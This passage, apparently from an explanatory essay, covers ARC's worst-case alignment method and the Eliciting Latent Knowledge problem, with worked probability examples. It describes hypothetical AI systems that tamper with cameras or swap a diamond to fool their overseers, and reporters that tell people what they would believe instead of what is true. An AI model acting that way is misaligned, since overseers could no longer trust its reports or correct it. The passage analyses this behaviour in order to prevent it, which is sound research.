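3. If there is one, add it to $W$ and return to the first step. If a long search finds none, $A$ is a serious candidate.

This procedure draws attention to problems that no training scheme has solved, because a world that exposes a quirk of one proposal stops mattering once the next proposal fixes it. A world that also defeats later proposals comes to dominate the research. Christiano encouraged this by looking for stories that would break a whole family of algorithms at once. When he had many failures and no new ideas, he tried to combine the failures into one account of why alignment might be impossible. He counted such an account as a second way to succeed, because it would show which extra facts about the world any working method has to rely on.

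By the time he spoke to Filan, he had focused for three to six months mostly on one case, in which a model's picture of the world uses different concepts from a human's. ARC built its first report around this case. Under the worst-case method, a problem can become a top priority even if it isn't common in practice, as long as it is possible and resists every fix the researchers have thought of.

### The builder and the breaker

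That report, by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, presents the method as a game for two players. ARC recommended it, in *ARC's first technical report*, as the clearest way to understand the organisation's methodology and its plan for solving alignment in the worst case. A builder proposes training strategies and a breaker tries to defeat them. The first round concerns a model that answers questions about the world, and it goes like this:

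1. The builder proposes to train the model on questions that people can answer with confidence, in the hope that it will also answer harder questions honestly.
2. The breaker describes a test case. The model and the people who label its training data both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with probabilities for how each depends on the others. But the two nets contain different variables.
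3. The builder describes the intended result in this test case, a model that translates what it has inferred into the variables people use.
4. The breaker describes a bad result that training might produce instead, a model that works out what people would believe and tells them that.

As with BAD and its honest counterpart, the two models perform equally well if the people labelling the data make no mistakes, so training could produce either. The breaker has shown only that training could produce the bad model, but Christiano and colleagues treat that possibility as enough to reject the strategy. The builder must then either find an argument that the bad result won't occur or propose something new.

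The breaker, in turn, must give a test case that specifies how the model computes its predictions and how people answer the training questions, since the outcome depends on both. The test case can leave out facts irrelevant to the strategy, such as who is president in 2024. It can be very unlikely, but not logically inconsistent or physically impossible. Christiano also ruled out test cases in which the strategy fails only because the model is too weak to understand language or roughly what people want.

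Christiano and colleagues concede in the report that real neural networks don't consist of one tidy Bayes net. The networks probably mix rough heuristics, deduction and other kinds of reasoning, including some that nobody has thought of. Christiano and colleagues keep the simple case because a realistic model is likely to do something similar to Bayes net inference at least some of the time. They also see no reason why messier reasoning would make honesty easier to train. In March, Christiano had argued that a larger and messier model is more likely to contain some part with any given good property, such as a neuron that people can easily interpret. But such a model is less likely to have that property in every part, which a safety method may require.

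One of Christiano's own stories shows how the plausibility test works. He used another atom-by-atom simulation of people, this time to attack imitative generalization. The story contradicted itself, because the computer running the simulation would be part of the simulated world and couldn't simulate itself in that much detail. But Christiano noticed that a model might use shortcuts for some parts of the world and still reason in terms more basic than human concepts, or simply alien to them. He could not rule out this version of the story, so the difficulty remained.

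### Why the work began on paper

The main attraction of the worst-case method was speed. It is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to establish how it behaves in practice, so a theorist can go through many proposals in the time one experiment would take. Extreme toy cases are also easier to reason about, and an algorithm meant to work in every case has to work in them too.

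Experiments on the models of 2021 had a further limitation. In the camera story, the model understands the world better than the people who judge it. A weaker model could pass every test because it isn't capable of the deception. Researchers can imitate this gap in understanding by having non-experts train a model on a subject and then asking experts to mark the results. Christiano recommended such experiments to Filan as a "nice little warm up environment". He saw working on paper as a way to prepare for systems that don't exist yet, since it covers many possible failures without requiring a forecast of which one will occur.

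The best outcome Christiano foresaw from theory was a convincing argument that an algorithm was safe, backed by years of failed attempts to break it. That would fall short of a proof. A theorist might show that a safe method needs only a bounded multiple of the resources an unsafe one needs, but engineers would still have to measure that multiple, and it matters a great deal whether it is 1.01 or 101. Christiano thought practical work would eventually need orders of magnitude more investment than theory, even if the theory succeeded. He also saw perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter. He therefore wanted both kinds of research to proceed at once.

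### Can any algorithm pass?

Shah liked the habit of keeping a definite algorithm in mind but wasn't sure how anyone would know when to reject it. Developers can never fully control what a model learns or how it will behave in new circumstances, and that worry seems to count against every algorithm. In Shah's story, developers train a model without considering some circumstance $C$, the model learns a rule of thumb $H$ that works in every case they did consider but fails in $C$, and then $C$ occurs. Even an amplified overseer will overlook something, so on Shah's reading no algorithm could ever pass.

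Christiano replied that this was basically where he started. He would then ask what $H$ and $C$ are, and why the combination leads the model to kill people instead of making an ordinary mistake. He would also ask why training produced this model, and try to rule out the story by finding another model that scores better in training or is easier to learn. A story counts as plausible if there is some way to fill in all its details consistently with what he knows about the world. But nobody can specify a billion parameters one at a time, so after adding a limited number of details he has to decide whether the story is believable enough.

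Christiano agreed that this takes discretion. Shah didn't think they really disagreed, but said that he couldn't reproduce Christiano's intuitions and so couldn't use the method himself. The reply does answer the original objection, because a general worry is no longer enough to reject an algorithm. But the method still depends on a judgement that two experienced researchers could not put into words for each other. An outsider can examine the story behind ARC's rejection of a proposal, but has much less to examine when ARC decides that no story remains.

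Other readers doubted that a worst-case solution exists. Christiano had called egregious misalignment an "extreme and somewhat strange failure mode", and one reader objected that any simple training scheme would produce it by default. Christiano compared it to badly insecure software, which is also common but results from avoidable design mistakes. He admitted that his hopes rested on this intuition. If someone asked for a bridge that stays up even in the worst case, his gut reaction would be to ask why that should be possible.

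Cryptography is a partial precedent, since its early researchers also told stories about how an attacker might learn a secret and only later arrived at exact definitions of security. One reader found the comparison grounds for pessimism because systems with security proofs still get broken. Christiano answered that theorists can usually describe attacks that such proofs don't cover, and that most people don't care enough about security to deal with those attacks. He added that alignment researchers are trying not to create an attacker, whereas cryptographers face attackers who already exist.

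The method doesn't account for how likely a failure is, and this is harder to defend. A reader who designs safety mechanisms for AI agents pointed out that one can always construct an extremely unlikely failure, and asked whether researchers could assume that dangerous prediction errors are rare and test that assumption by experiment. Christiano's rules do allow added assumptions, and he gave the example of the "strategy-stealing assumption", roughly that people with aligned AI can copy whatever strategies an unaligned AI would use to gain influence. But assuming that errors are rare would remove much of the reason for working on the worst case. A company deciding how to spend its safety budget needs to know which failures are likely, not just which are possible. A list of possible failures is more useful to someone looking for a method that will still work on systems nobody has built yet.

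In March Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, and he told Filan it was about even. He based this on what he called a "soup of optimistic intuitions". Problems in theoretical computer science often yield either a solution or a clear reason why there isn't one, and he hoped the same would be true of worst-case alignment. He knew that people on both sides of him disagreed. Some researchers at AI companies expected him to work for years without making progress and then give up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older non-profit, was very pessimistic about aligning anything resembling current deep learning.

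Christiano set himself a rough deadline of the end of 2022. He told Filan that if the theory was going nowhere, he would pretty much know by then and could wind it down. Christiano and colleagues named the same date in ARC's first report, and were optimistic that by then they would either have made significant progress towards a solution or have a clear sense of why the problem is hard. ARC continued to focus on theory well after that date. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account of two weeks at its Berkeley office, describes ARC as having a reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract.

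## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows about the world, including facts its overseers cannot check. A fact is latent for someone who can only infer it. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and points out that in ELK the facts are latent for the person asking. The model may have observed them directly, or it may just be better at interpreting the same evidence. For instance, a drone operator may receive every laser scan the drone makes but be unable to interpret them.

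### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The right combination of actuator movements can stop even a sophisticated robber. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the actuators, so an AI system operates them. The system is a version of the benchmark planner that Christiano had attacked in March 2021. Its predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. A second model learns to predict how people would judge that footage, and a search picks a sequence of actions whose footage they should judge favourably.

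Nobody has to understand the vault's actions, so it can use plans that no human could have devised. As in the March story, some of those plans only look good on camera, because they swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an explanation for general readers, imagines a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The thief doesn't need to outwit the system, because people reward it for footage of a diamond and the photograph provides that footage.

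The owner could install more cameras and have them watch one another. Christiano and colleagues thought this sensible but did not want to rely on it, because it may fail against sufficiently complex plans. They also disliked the idea of adding sensor after sensor to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. A guard who visits the room and writes a report is one more sensor, and in the worst case the system incapacitates the guard and writes the report itself. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes a still harder case, in which the plan disconnects the camera and actuators from the real vault and connects them to a convincing simulation, so that no later test will reveal anything wrong.

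Christiano and colleagues wanted to use information the system already has. Suppose a robber is going to tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond, and the predictor correctly forecasts that footage. After the tampering, the footage no longer depends on what is in the room, so the predictor must have taken the tampering into account to forecast it reliably. In that sense the predictor knows about the tampering. The fact is also easy to state, because people understand what it means for a camera to show something other than the room in front of it, and the question doesn't involve whether the AI is lying or what it wants. If the owner could get an honest answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", a "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if the owner never found out how the trick worked.

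### Adding a reporter

To get such answers, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter to the predictor. They picture the predictor as working in two stages, first inferring what is happening and then turning the result into footage. The reporter is a second output, or "head", that shares the first stage and turns its result into answers to questions.

The builder's first proposal, the baseline plan, is to train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence. A weak AI operates the vault, so that people can follow everything it does from the footage and the list of actions. It sometimes tampers with the sensors, but only in ways that are obvious to them. People label these episodes, and the reporter learns to match the labels. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that the reporter would stay honest once a stronger AI ran the vault, because the predictor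 has already done the hard work of understanding the situation and the reporter might only have to put the result into words.

Christiano had set out the same plan in mid-2021, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, for an AI system that makes money for its user and also answers questions. If the system buys a stock because it predicts a merger, it should tell the user about the merger, and if it inferred the merger from a month of talks between executives, it should mention the talks too. He called this honest behaviour the "intended policy". The alternative was an "instrumental policy", which gives whatever answers score well in training, much like the model called BAD in the 2020 discussion of inaccessible information.

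After seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that many of those optimistic about alignment expected some version of this plan to work, but many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole project. Christiano had avoided the plan because he feared the instrumental policy, but he wanted to find the simplest case in which the plan failed before concluding that the problem was hard. ARC's report uses Bayes nets to describe such a case.

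### Reasoning with a Bayes net

In a Bayes net, an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability of any assignment of values to all the variables.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take three variables: $D$, whether the diamond is in the room; $T$, whether something has rigged the camera to show a recording of the diamond; and $V$, what the footage shows. Arrows run from $D$ and $T$ to $V$, so

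$$P(D,T,V) = P(D)\,P(T)\,P(V \mid D,T).$$

Suppose the diamond is in the room with probability 0.9 and the camera is rigged with probability 0.01. A working camera shows what is there, and a rigged one always shows a diamond. This gives four possible situations.

| Diamond | Camera | Probability | Footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the room | working | 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 | diamond |
| in the room | rigged | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | diamond |
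| gone | working | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | empty pedestal |
| gone | rigged | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | diamond |

Someone who sees a diamond on the screen can cross out the third row. The other three rows add up to 0.901, and the two with a rigged camera contribute 0.010 of that. The chance that the camera is rigged is therefore 0.010/0.901, or about 1%. Inference means working back from what one sees to the probable state of everything else. A realistic net has far too many combinations to list, so a real system would have to approximate.

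In ARC's test case, both the predictor and the people who label its data reason this way, but with different nets. The predictor fixes the variables for the early footage and the actions, infers the rest, and reads off the later footage. If it predicts a diamond on screen because of tampering, some of its inferred probabilities must reflect the tampering. The people see the whole clip and the list of actions, and infer everything else with their own net.

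Suppose the two nets differ only in what can rig the camera. In the people's net, the chance of a rigged camera is 95% if a robot arm hangs a picture in front of the lens and 1% otherwise. The predictor's net includes this and also a variable for a memory fault that people don't know about. Christiano and colleagues mention such a fault, in which repeatedly accessing one location in a computer's memory corrupts nearby locations and so helps to corrupt the camera. Suppose also that the chance of a rigged camera is 98% when the actions include this pattern of memory access.

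### Two reporters with the same score

A direct translator answers from $z$, everything the predictor has inferred about the world. It needs a function $f$ that turns the predictor's variables into human ones, so that it can answer from $f(z)$. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the predictor records what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond only as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". Here $f$ finds the diamond's coordinates and checks which description fits.

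A human simulator answers questions with what a human would believe after seeing the same evidence. It takes only the actions $a$ and the footage $v(z)$ from the predictor, applies the human inference $h$ to them, and answers from the result, $h(a, v(z))$. Anything the predictor has inferred that doesn't show in the actions or the footage therefore has no effect on its answers. In the report's words, the direct translator fills in the human's net with what the human "should believe", while the human simulator fills it in with what the human "would believe".

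Suppose the owner asks whether something has rigged the camera, and each reporter answers "yes" if it puts the chance above 50%. The first three rows below are training episodes with a weak AI in control. In the last row, a stronger AI uses the memory fault.

| Episode | Footage | Direct translator | Human simulator | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary actions, diamond stays | diamond | 1%, no | 1%, no | no |
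| ordinary actions, robber takes diamond | empty pedestal | 0%, no | 0%, no | no |
| arm hangs a picture over the lens | diamond | 95%, yes | 95%, yes | yes |
| memory fault rigs the camera | diamond | 98%, yes | 1%, no | yes |

If training consists of a thousand episodes like the first three, both reporters answer every question correctly, so their losses are equal and the labels favour neither. They disagree only in the last row, which is the kind of case the owner needed a reporter for. If the owner ends up with the human simulator, they are back to choosing plans by how they look, and plans that fool people by tampering can again score well in the search.

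Some bad rule will always fit a finite set of examples, such as one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". Christiano and colleagues set such rules aside because ordinary methods for preventing overfitting should deal with them. The human simulator is more worrying because it is also a natural rule. People produced the labels by looking at footage and actions and inferring what had happened, and the human simulator does the same.

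In the mid-2021 version, Christiano worried that models that already predict human behaviour as part of their main task could reuse that ability to answer questions. The report drops the assumption that the predictor contains a model of people, since the reporter can learn one itself. This makes the counterexample simpler and more general, and hiding the predictor's knowledge of people from the reporter would not remove the danger.

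Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no general way to specify the translating function, or even to show that one must exist. Their intuition is that both nets make good predictions because both correspond to reality, so it should be possible to translate from one to the other by way of reality. They also give an example in which the right translation is clear, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules depending on their neighbours. The predictor models individual cells. The imaginary people see only the number of living cells in blocks of 1,000 by 1,000, and from these counts they infer objects such as a "D", which has five cells and moves diagonally. To answer how likely it is that a D is at a certain place, the direct translator adds up the probability of every history in which the right pattern of cells appears there. The human simulator converts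 each history into counts and computes what people would infer from them.

In its announcement of the report, ARC summed up the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. When the two use different concepts, researchers call the task of matching them ontology identification.

### A single wrong label

So far the labellers have made no mistakes. Suppose that in one of the thousand training episodes the weak AI triggers the memory fault. The labeller sees a diamond and writes that nobody has rigged the camera. The direct translator answers that someone has, which is true but counts as an error because it contradicts the label. The human simulator makes the same mistake as the labeller and keeps its perfect score. Training that minimises the number of errors will now select the human simulator.

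*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives an everyday version of the problem. Developers want a language model to stop repeating superstitions, such as the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. They mark a long list of answers right or wrong, but make one mistake. The rule "say what the developers think is true" now fits the whole list, while "tell the truth" does not.

Whether labelling mistakes favour the human simulator depends on the kind of mistake. If a labeller occasionally presses the wrong key at random, no reporter can predict when, and honest answers may still score best. The human simulator gains an advantage when the mistakes follow a pattern it can learn. Friedl and colleagues prove a strong version of this for an idealised agent that performs optimally under every change in its circumstances. Under some technical conditions, if the evaluator makes learnable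 mistakes in training, every such agent will give the evaluator's answers rather than honest ones.

Some researchers saw errors of this kind as the main obstacle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, expected that for sufficiently powerful AI the best classifier of the labels would always take account of the person who produced them. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about reducing the errors. They suggested penalising an answer only when people judge it unambiguously worse than some alternative, so that a reporter gains nothing by copying a labeller's choice of words. A second AI could point out how a label might be wrong, and people could leave out any episode they then felt unsure about. Developers could also look for the few labels that most influence the reporter's behaviour in confusing cases, and check or discard them.

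The tolerable error rate depends on how many examples the reporter needs to learn from. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. Christiano and colleagues thought the hardest cases might need far more examples, and they considered error rates as low as one in a billion. That seemed achievable with enough care, though taking that much care with every example might cost too much.

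But Friedl and colleagues also prove that correcting the labels doesn't guarantee an honest agent. Suppose the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. An honest agent and one that gives the evaluator's answers then perform equally well in training, so a training method that is indifferent between equally good agents may produce the second. They conclude in their abstract that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent "with certainty".

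The result leaves open how often such training would fail. Someone who would accept a method that usually works can read it as a warning, but under ARC's worst-case method the possibility of failure is enough to reject the plan. The proof also doesn't cover training methods that favour one kind of agent for reasons other than its score. ARC had already turned to such methods, in the form of penalties meant to fall more heavily on bad reporters than on honest ones. Christiano and colleagues worked first on breaking the tie between honest and bad reporters when the labels were perfect, because they expected that a method that did so would also tolerate a few labelling mistakes.

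### The formal statement

Christiano and colleagues state the problem for any model trained by gradient descent, of which the vault's predictor is one example. They start from an unaligned benchmark: an architecture $M_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, a loss function $\mathcal{L}$, and an optimisation procedure that selects parameters $\theta^*$ to make the loss small. A solution supplies a modified architecture $M^+_\theta$ with the same inputs and outputs, which can also answer a question $Q$ in natural language after it has produced all its other outputs. It also supplies a training procedure that uses a similar amount of computation. The trained model $M^+_{\theta^+}$ has to meet three conditions:

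1. It runs in about the same time as the benchmark $M_{\theta^*}$.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss is similar to $\mathcal{L}(M_{\theta^*})$.
3. When someone asks $Q$, it gives an answer $A$ that it does not unambiguously "know" is worse than another answer $A'$.

ARC limits running time, loss and training cost because it requires a safe method to be competitive. Without these limits, developers could make the problem easier by using a predictor too weak to devise plans that people can't follow.

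The condition on answers concerns honesty rather than accuracy. If a fake diamond fools the predictor as well, the reporter may say that the diamond is safe. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they are wrong and the referee repeats their call, the referee is honest but mistaken. In their definition, an answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is honest if it is the agent's best guess. That is, for every other possible value $\hat{y}$,

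$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid o),$$

where $o$ is what the agent has observed and $\mathcal{M}^A$ is the agent's own model of the world, including its probabilities. This makes honesty precise, but Friedl and colleagues have to assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the world people are asking about. They say openly that this sets aside any mismatch in concepts, the difficulty that ARC had put at the centre. They also ask what an honest answer would even be if the question concerned a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model.

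### What it takes for a model to know something

ARC's report offers no formal definition of knowledge, and its authors didn't expect to have one until they had solved the problem. They give a list of features instead. If a model answers $A$ when all of these hold, they count that as strong evidence that it knew $A'$ was better:

- The question is plainly about something in the world, $Z$, both in this case and in the relevant training examples.
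- $A$ and $A'$ are very different answers.
- $Z$ has observable effects, which people roughly understand.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words, and it answers correctly where people can judge $Z$ and a correct answer lowers its loss.
- $Z$ matters to the task the model was trained for, so that the best output would be different if $Z$ were different.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks $Z$, and the model has a lower loss because of it.
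- In this particular case, that feature makes the model's output score much better in the real world, where $A'$ is right, than it would if $A$ were the better answer.

In the illustration, $Z$ is whether something has rigged the camera. Suppose the vault's actions trigger the memory fault and the diamond is gone. The predictor forecasts footage of a diamond, and the forecast is accurate because the camera is rigged. If the camera were working, it would show an empty pedestal and the same forecast would be badly wrong. A human simulator that reports a working camera therefore contradicts the rest of the model's computation.

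These tests partly answer the reader who doubted that a model must have discovered Newtonian mechanics because it predicts the planets well, since a model can predict accurately and still fail them. A predictor might have learnt only that a certain pattern of actions comes before footage of a diamond, with nothing in its computation to distinguish a rigged camera from a safe diamond. It would fail the test about tracking $Z$, and it would have no knowledge of the tampering for the reporter to report. A test case with Bayes nets can't settle whether real networks contain features that pass.

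Christiano and colleagues didn't claim that every item on the list was necessary for knowledge, or that they could check the items in an arbitrary model. Even in a case that had all of them, the model might still not seem to know. They ultimately relied on human judgment, which they called unsatisfying. They thought it good enough for the time being because every approach they had examined failed in cases where nobody would seriously dispute that the model knew better. If researchers ever came to argue over whether a model "really knew", Christiano and colleagues would count that as significant progress.

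### Why the questions are narrow

ARC restricted the problem to what it called narrow elicitation, which covers only questions that already mean something to the person asking, in cases where the right answer would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened. A robber who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has clearly stolen it, but it is less clear whether a robber has stolen it if he replaces its atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms over many years, so a reporter that gives a debatable answer in that case hasn't failed.

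The reporter does not have to explain ideas that people lack. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain influence his neurons. If Alice asks him for a random number and he says "7", the reporter may attribute this to chance, because people have no better explanation. But if she asks for the capital of France and he says "Paris", people would explain this by saying that he remembers the fact and is willing to share it. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that does this, reporting that he answered from memory would be plainly wrong.

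The reporter mainly has to tell people whether things look normal for the normal reason. A chair looks the same at 7:06 as at 7:05 because chairs stay as they are. If somebody replaced it in between with a carefully chosen copy, the reporter must not answer that the original chair has been there all along. The report applies the same test to footage of happy people. The camera might be facing a moving picture, or the people on screen might be actors or automata. Each of these can look normal only because someone made it look that way.

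Christiano and colleagues thought there was a good chance that answers to such modest questions would be enough for people to use powerful AI safely. People could ask whether they will be fed, unharmed and free to think over the next 24 hours, rather than which distant future is best, and use the answers to choose which future version of themselves to trust with later decisions. That person would choose a successor in the same way, and so on, until someone understood enough to judge the larger questions. The AI would meanwhile have to keep people safe and preserve their options, and the proposal assumes it can do both fairly easily while competing with other systems.

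Narrow questions do not expose subtle manipulation. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a ten-second advertisement, designed by a brilliant marketer, whose viewer ends up devoting their life to making paperclips five years later. Nothing in between looks wrong to the viewer, so an honest reporter would have nothing to flag. They suggested comparing many possible futures in which the viewer sees different advertisements that seem equally harmless beforehand. If the viewer comes to care about paperclips in only one of them, that conclusion is suspect, even if nobody can explain how the advertisement worked. They called this their best current guess, and were unsure whether an AI could answer questions about so many futures that never happen.

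## Why stronger overseers do not remove the problem

The baseline plan fails because every label comes from someone who saw only the footage and the list of actions, so a reporter that copies this person's reasoning matches every label. The obvious fix is to find labellers who know more. Suppose some training episodes would fool an ordinary observer, but the developers can find out what happened in another way. A reporter that imitates the observer gets those episodes wrong, while one that reports what the predictor has inferred gets them right.

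Debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling all aim to produce better-informed labellers. By 2021 researchers had many doubts about these schemes, including the problem of obfuscated arguments, but Christiano and colleagues set the doubts aside. They assumed that such methods yield AI assistants that do research and honestly describe the results as well as their abilities, time and resources allow. After exploring what could go wrong with debate and amplification, Christiano had come to think that the most severe difficulties arise "even in this optimistic case".

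The argument for this takes three more rounds of the game between builder and breaker. In each round, the builder finds a better source of labels, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that also matches those labels.

### Labels from whoever planned the trick

The builder starts by having a trusted person operate the vault by hand and try to fool the people watching. The operator then labels the episode, since someone who has just planned to tamper with the camera knows it is unreliable, even if nobody watching could tell.

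An observer as intelligent as the operator can still miss an attack on the camera. Suppose people could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in it. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. A similarly intelligent observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that the camera works. An observer who considers three vulnerabilities at random has a 3% chance of including the right one. The observer's task can also be much harder than this. If the operator encrypts a message, an equally intelligent observer might need an astronomically long time to recover the text.

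A reporter that simulates the observer will therefore contradict many of the operator's labels. The direct translator does better, though not perfectly, because the operator may occasionally think of a trick that also fools the predictor.

The breaker replies that the operator used only ideas that people already have. If the operator explained the plan, the observer would follow it. The original human simulator answers from $h(a, v(z))$, where $h$ is ordinary human inference from the actions and the footage. A better simulator replaces $h$ with $h^*$, the best inference it can make using human concepts. This simulator checks all hundred vulnerabilities and finds number 9.

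This reporter matches the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does. If the predictor correctly forecast that the footage would look normal, it must have spotted the vulnerability, and a reporter that tries equally hard can spot it too. If the predictor missed the vulnerability, the direct translator has nothing true to report and also gets the episode wrong. Christiano and colleagues admit that the argument has subtleties, because it depends on how hard the inference is. But if it holds, the direct translator does not match the labels better than this reporter on any training episode.

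The two reporters still differ over things that people have no concept of, such as the memory fault that corrupts the camera. No operator would plan to use a fault that nobody knows about. When the stronger AI uses it, the improved simulator has nothing to check for and reports a working camera. In effect, it predicts the answers of an operator who triggered the fault by luck and is as surprised as anyone. Christiano and colleagues concede that luck is a poor explanation for something so improbable. The most plausible explanation might be even worse, for example that someone has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI now makes the decisions.

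### Labels from people with AI assistants

The labellers lack some of the predictor's concepts, so the builder next proposes teaching the labellers. People improve their understanding of the world by reading, studying and weighing arguments, and humanity does so by making observations, proposing hypotheses and running experiments. Christiano and colleagues call all of this "doing science". It may be too slow if AI systems learn extremely quickly, so the builder would speed it up with AI assistants trained by debate or amplification.

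If the assistants discover the memory fault and explain it, the operator can build a plan around it and label the episode correctly. A reporter that reasons only with people's original concepts gets this label wrong.

The breaker replies that gradient descent may learn some things with less computation than any process of explaining them would need. Gradient descent produces the predictor's net by making whatever adjustments fit the data, while the assistants improve the human net only through changes that people understand. The adjustments don't correspond to the assistants' changes, and either process might acquire a particular piece of knowledge with less computation than the other.

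Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shape a protein folds into. They find it very plausible that a model that can break down and explain why a particular protein folds the way it does would cost significantly more to train than a more powerful successor to AlphaFold. In that case, the best way to understand biology might be to train large networks on biological data, and biologists might know nothing about those networks except that they predict well.

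Some invented figures show how this defeats the builder. Training the vault's predictor takes 100 units of computation, and the developers have 10 more available for safety. Explaining everything the predictor has learned would take 500, so the assistants can explain only part of it. The breaker's new reporter does the best inference it can in the best net that people can reach on this budget. As far as people and their assistants can tell, all its answers in training are correct. If the stronger AI later tampers with the camera using something they did not have enough computation to learn, the reporter misses it.

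In 2020 Christiano expected that amplification would never produce some kinds of knowledge. The argument about cost does not depend on this. Even if amplification could eventually produce everything the predictor knows, it might still fail the test, because developers could have trained a much more capable unaligned model for the same money.

### Imitative generalization

Gradient descent is good at finding regularities, so perhaps people could use it to choose their own beliefs. Christiano proposed a way to do this in 2020, about a month after he described inaccessible information, and called it "learning the prior". Barnes gave a fuller account in 2021 under the name "imitative generalization".

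A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the data. A neural network has a kind of prior too, because training favours some of the rules that fit the data over others. But this preference depends on details of the training method and may be nothing like human judgement, so the network may learn a rule that people would dismiss as silly.

In Barnes's example, the task is to name dog breeds, and the labellers are familiar with dogs but don't know the breeds. They have a labelled set of photographs, $D$, in which every husky stands on snow, and an unlabelled set, $D'$, in which some huskies stand on grass. A network trained on $D$ may learn that a photograph with a white lower half shows a husky, and then fail on the huskies standing on grass. People would find this rule much less believable than one about the dog itself.

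Imitative generalization looks for a set of instructions, $Z$, that people find believable and that helps them predict the labels:

$$Z^* = \arg\max_Z \Big[\log P_H(Z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P_H(y \mid x, Z)\Big].$$

Here $P_H(Z)$ is the probability people assign to $Z$ before seeing $D$, and $P_H(y \mid x, Z)$ is the probability they assign to the label $y$ for the photograph $x$ if they assume $Z$ is true. By Bayes' rule, $Z^*$ is the hypothesis people would find most probable if they could take in all of $D$ and update on it correctly.

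Suppose $D$ contains a hundred photographs of huskies, and take three candidates with invented probabilities. Using natural logarithms, the scores are as follows.

| Instruction $Z$ | Prior | Probability of each correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| huskies are big, fluffy dogs that resemble wolves | 0.1 | 0.95 | −7.4 |
| a photograph with a white lower half shows a husky | 0.0001 | 0.95 | −14.3 |
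| a dog is equally likely to be any of ten breeds | 0.5 | 0.1 | −231.0 |

The rules about snow and wolves fit the labels equally well, so the choice between them depends on the human prior. The vague rule is the easiest to believe, but it scores much worse than the other two because it predicts so little.

Nobody could score every possible $Z$ by hand, so models take over most of the work:

1. People judge how plausible sample instructions are, and label photographs while taking given instructions as true. Two models learn to predict these judgements.
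2. A search uses the two models to look for a $Z$ with a high score. As it reaches new candidates, people supply fresh judgements and the models retrain on them.
3. People use the best $Z$ to label a random sample of $D'$.
4. A final model learns from these labels and handles the rest of $D'$.

People generalize from snow to grass with the help of $Z$, so no network has to. The final model trains on a random sample of the same photographs it will have to label, but this only ensures good answers on average. A reader pointed out that a model could still give a catastrophic answer so rarely that it would probably get through training, and Christiano agreed that developers would need some other protection against this.

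With only a few pages of instructions, people would make roughly human-level predictions. To do better, Christiano wanted $Z$ to be more like a library of facts and rules of thumb. Two AI systems could debate what to predict for a photograph, assuming everything in the library were true, and quote short passages to a person who had read almost none of it. The text might run to trillions of words, so nobody would write it out in full. Another model would produce whichever part someone needed.

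Some knowledge is hard to put into words. Barnes suggested that $Z$ could instead be a neural network with notes attached, such as "neuron 327 responds to dogs' ears". People could then use the network's vision without describing it pixel by pixel. But a neuron that detects snow could be labelled "husky" without making the predictions on $D$ any worse. Barnes hoped the human prior would catch this error, since people would find it odd if snow could trigger a "husky" neuron with no contribution from ears, coat or tail.

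In 2020 Christiano was excited by the proposal because he thought it might resolve the problem of inaccessible information, which he had expected to require a larger reworking of amplification and debate. He later came to think that $Z$ would have to reflect the structure of the unaligned network in a form people could work with. He found this really hard, and wondered whether it just restated the original problem. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, an overview written for a research training programme, treats the idea as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan. A comment below it mentions ELK as one of the things that might let developers restrict a model to acting on a knowledge base people can read. The method that was supposed to supply honest labels might therefore need a solution to ELK.

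### A model of the world without diamonds

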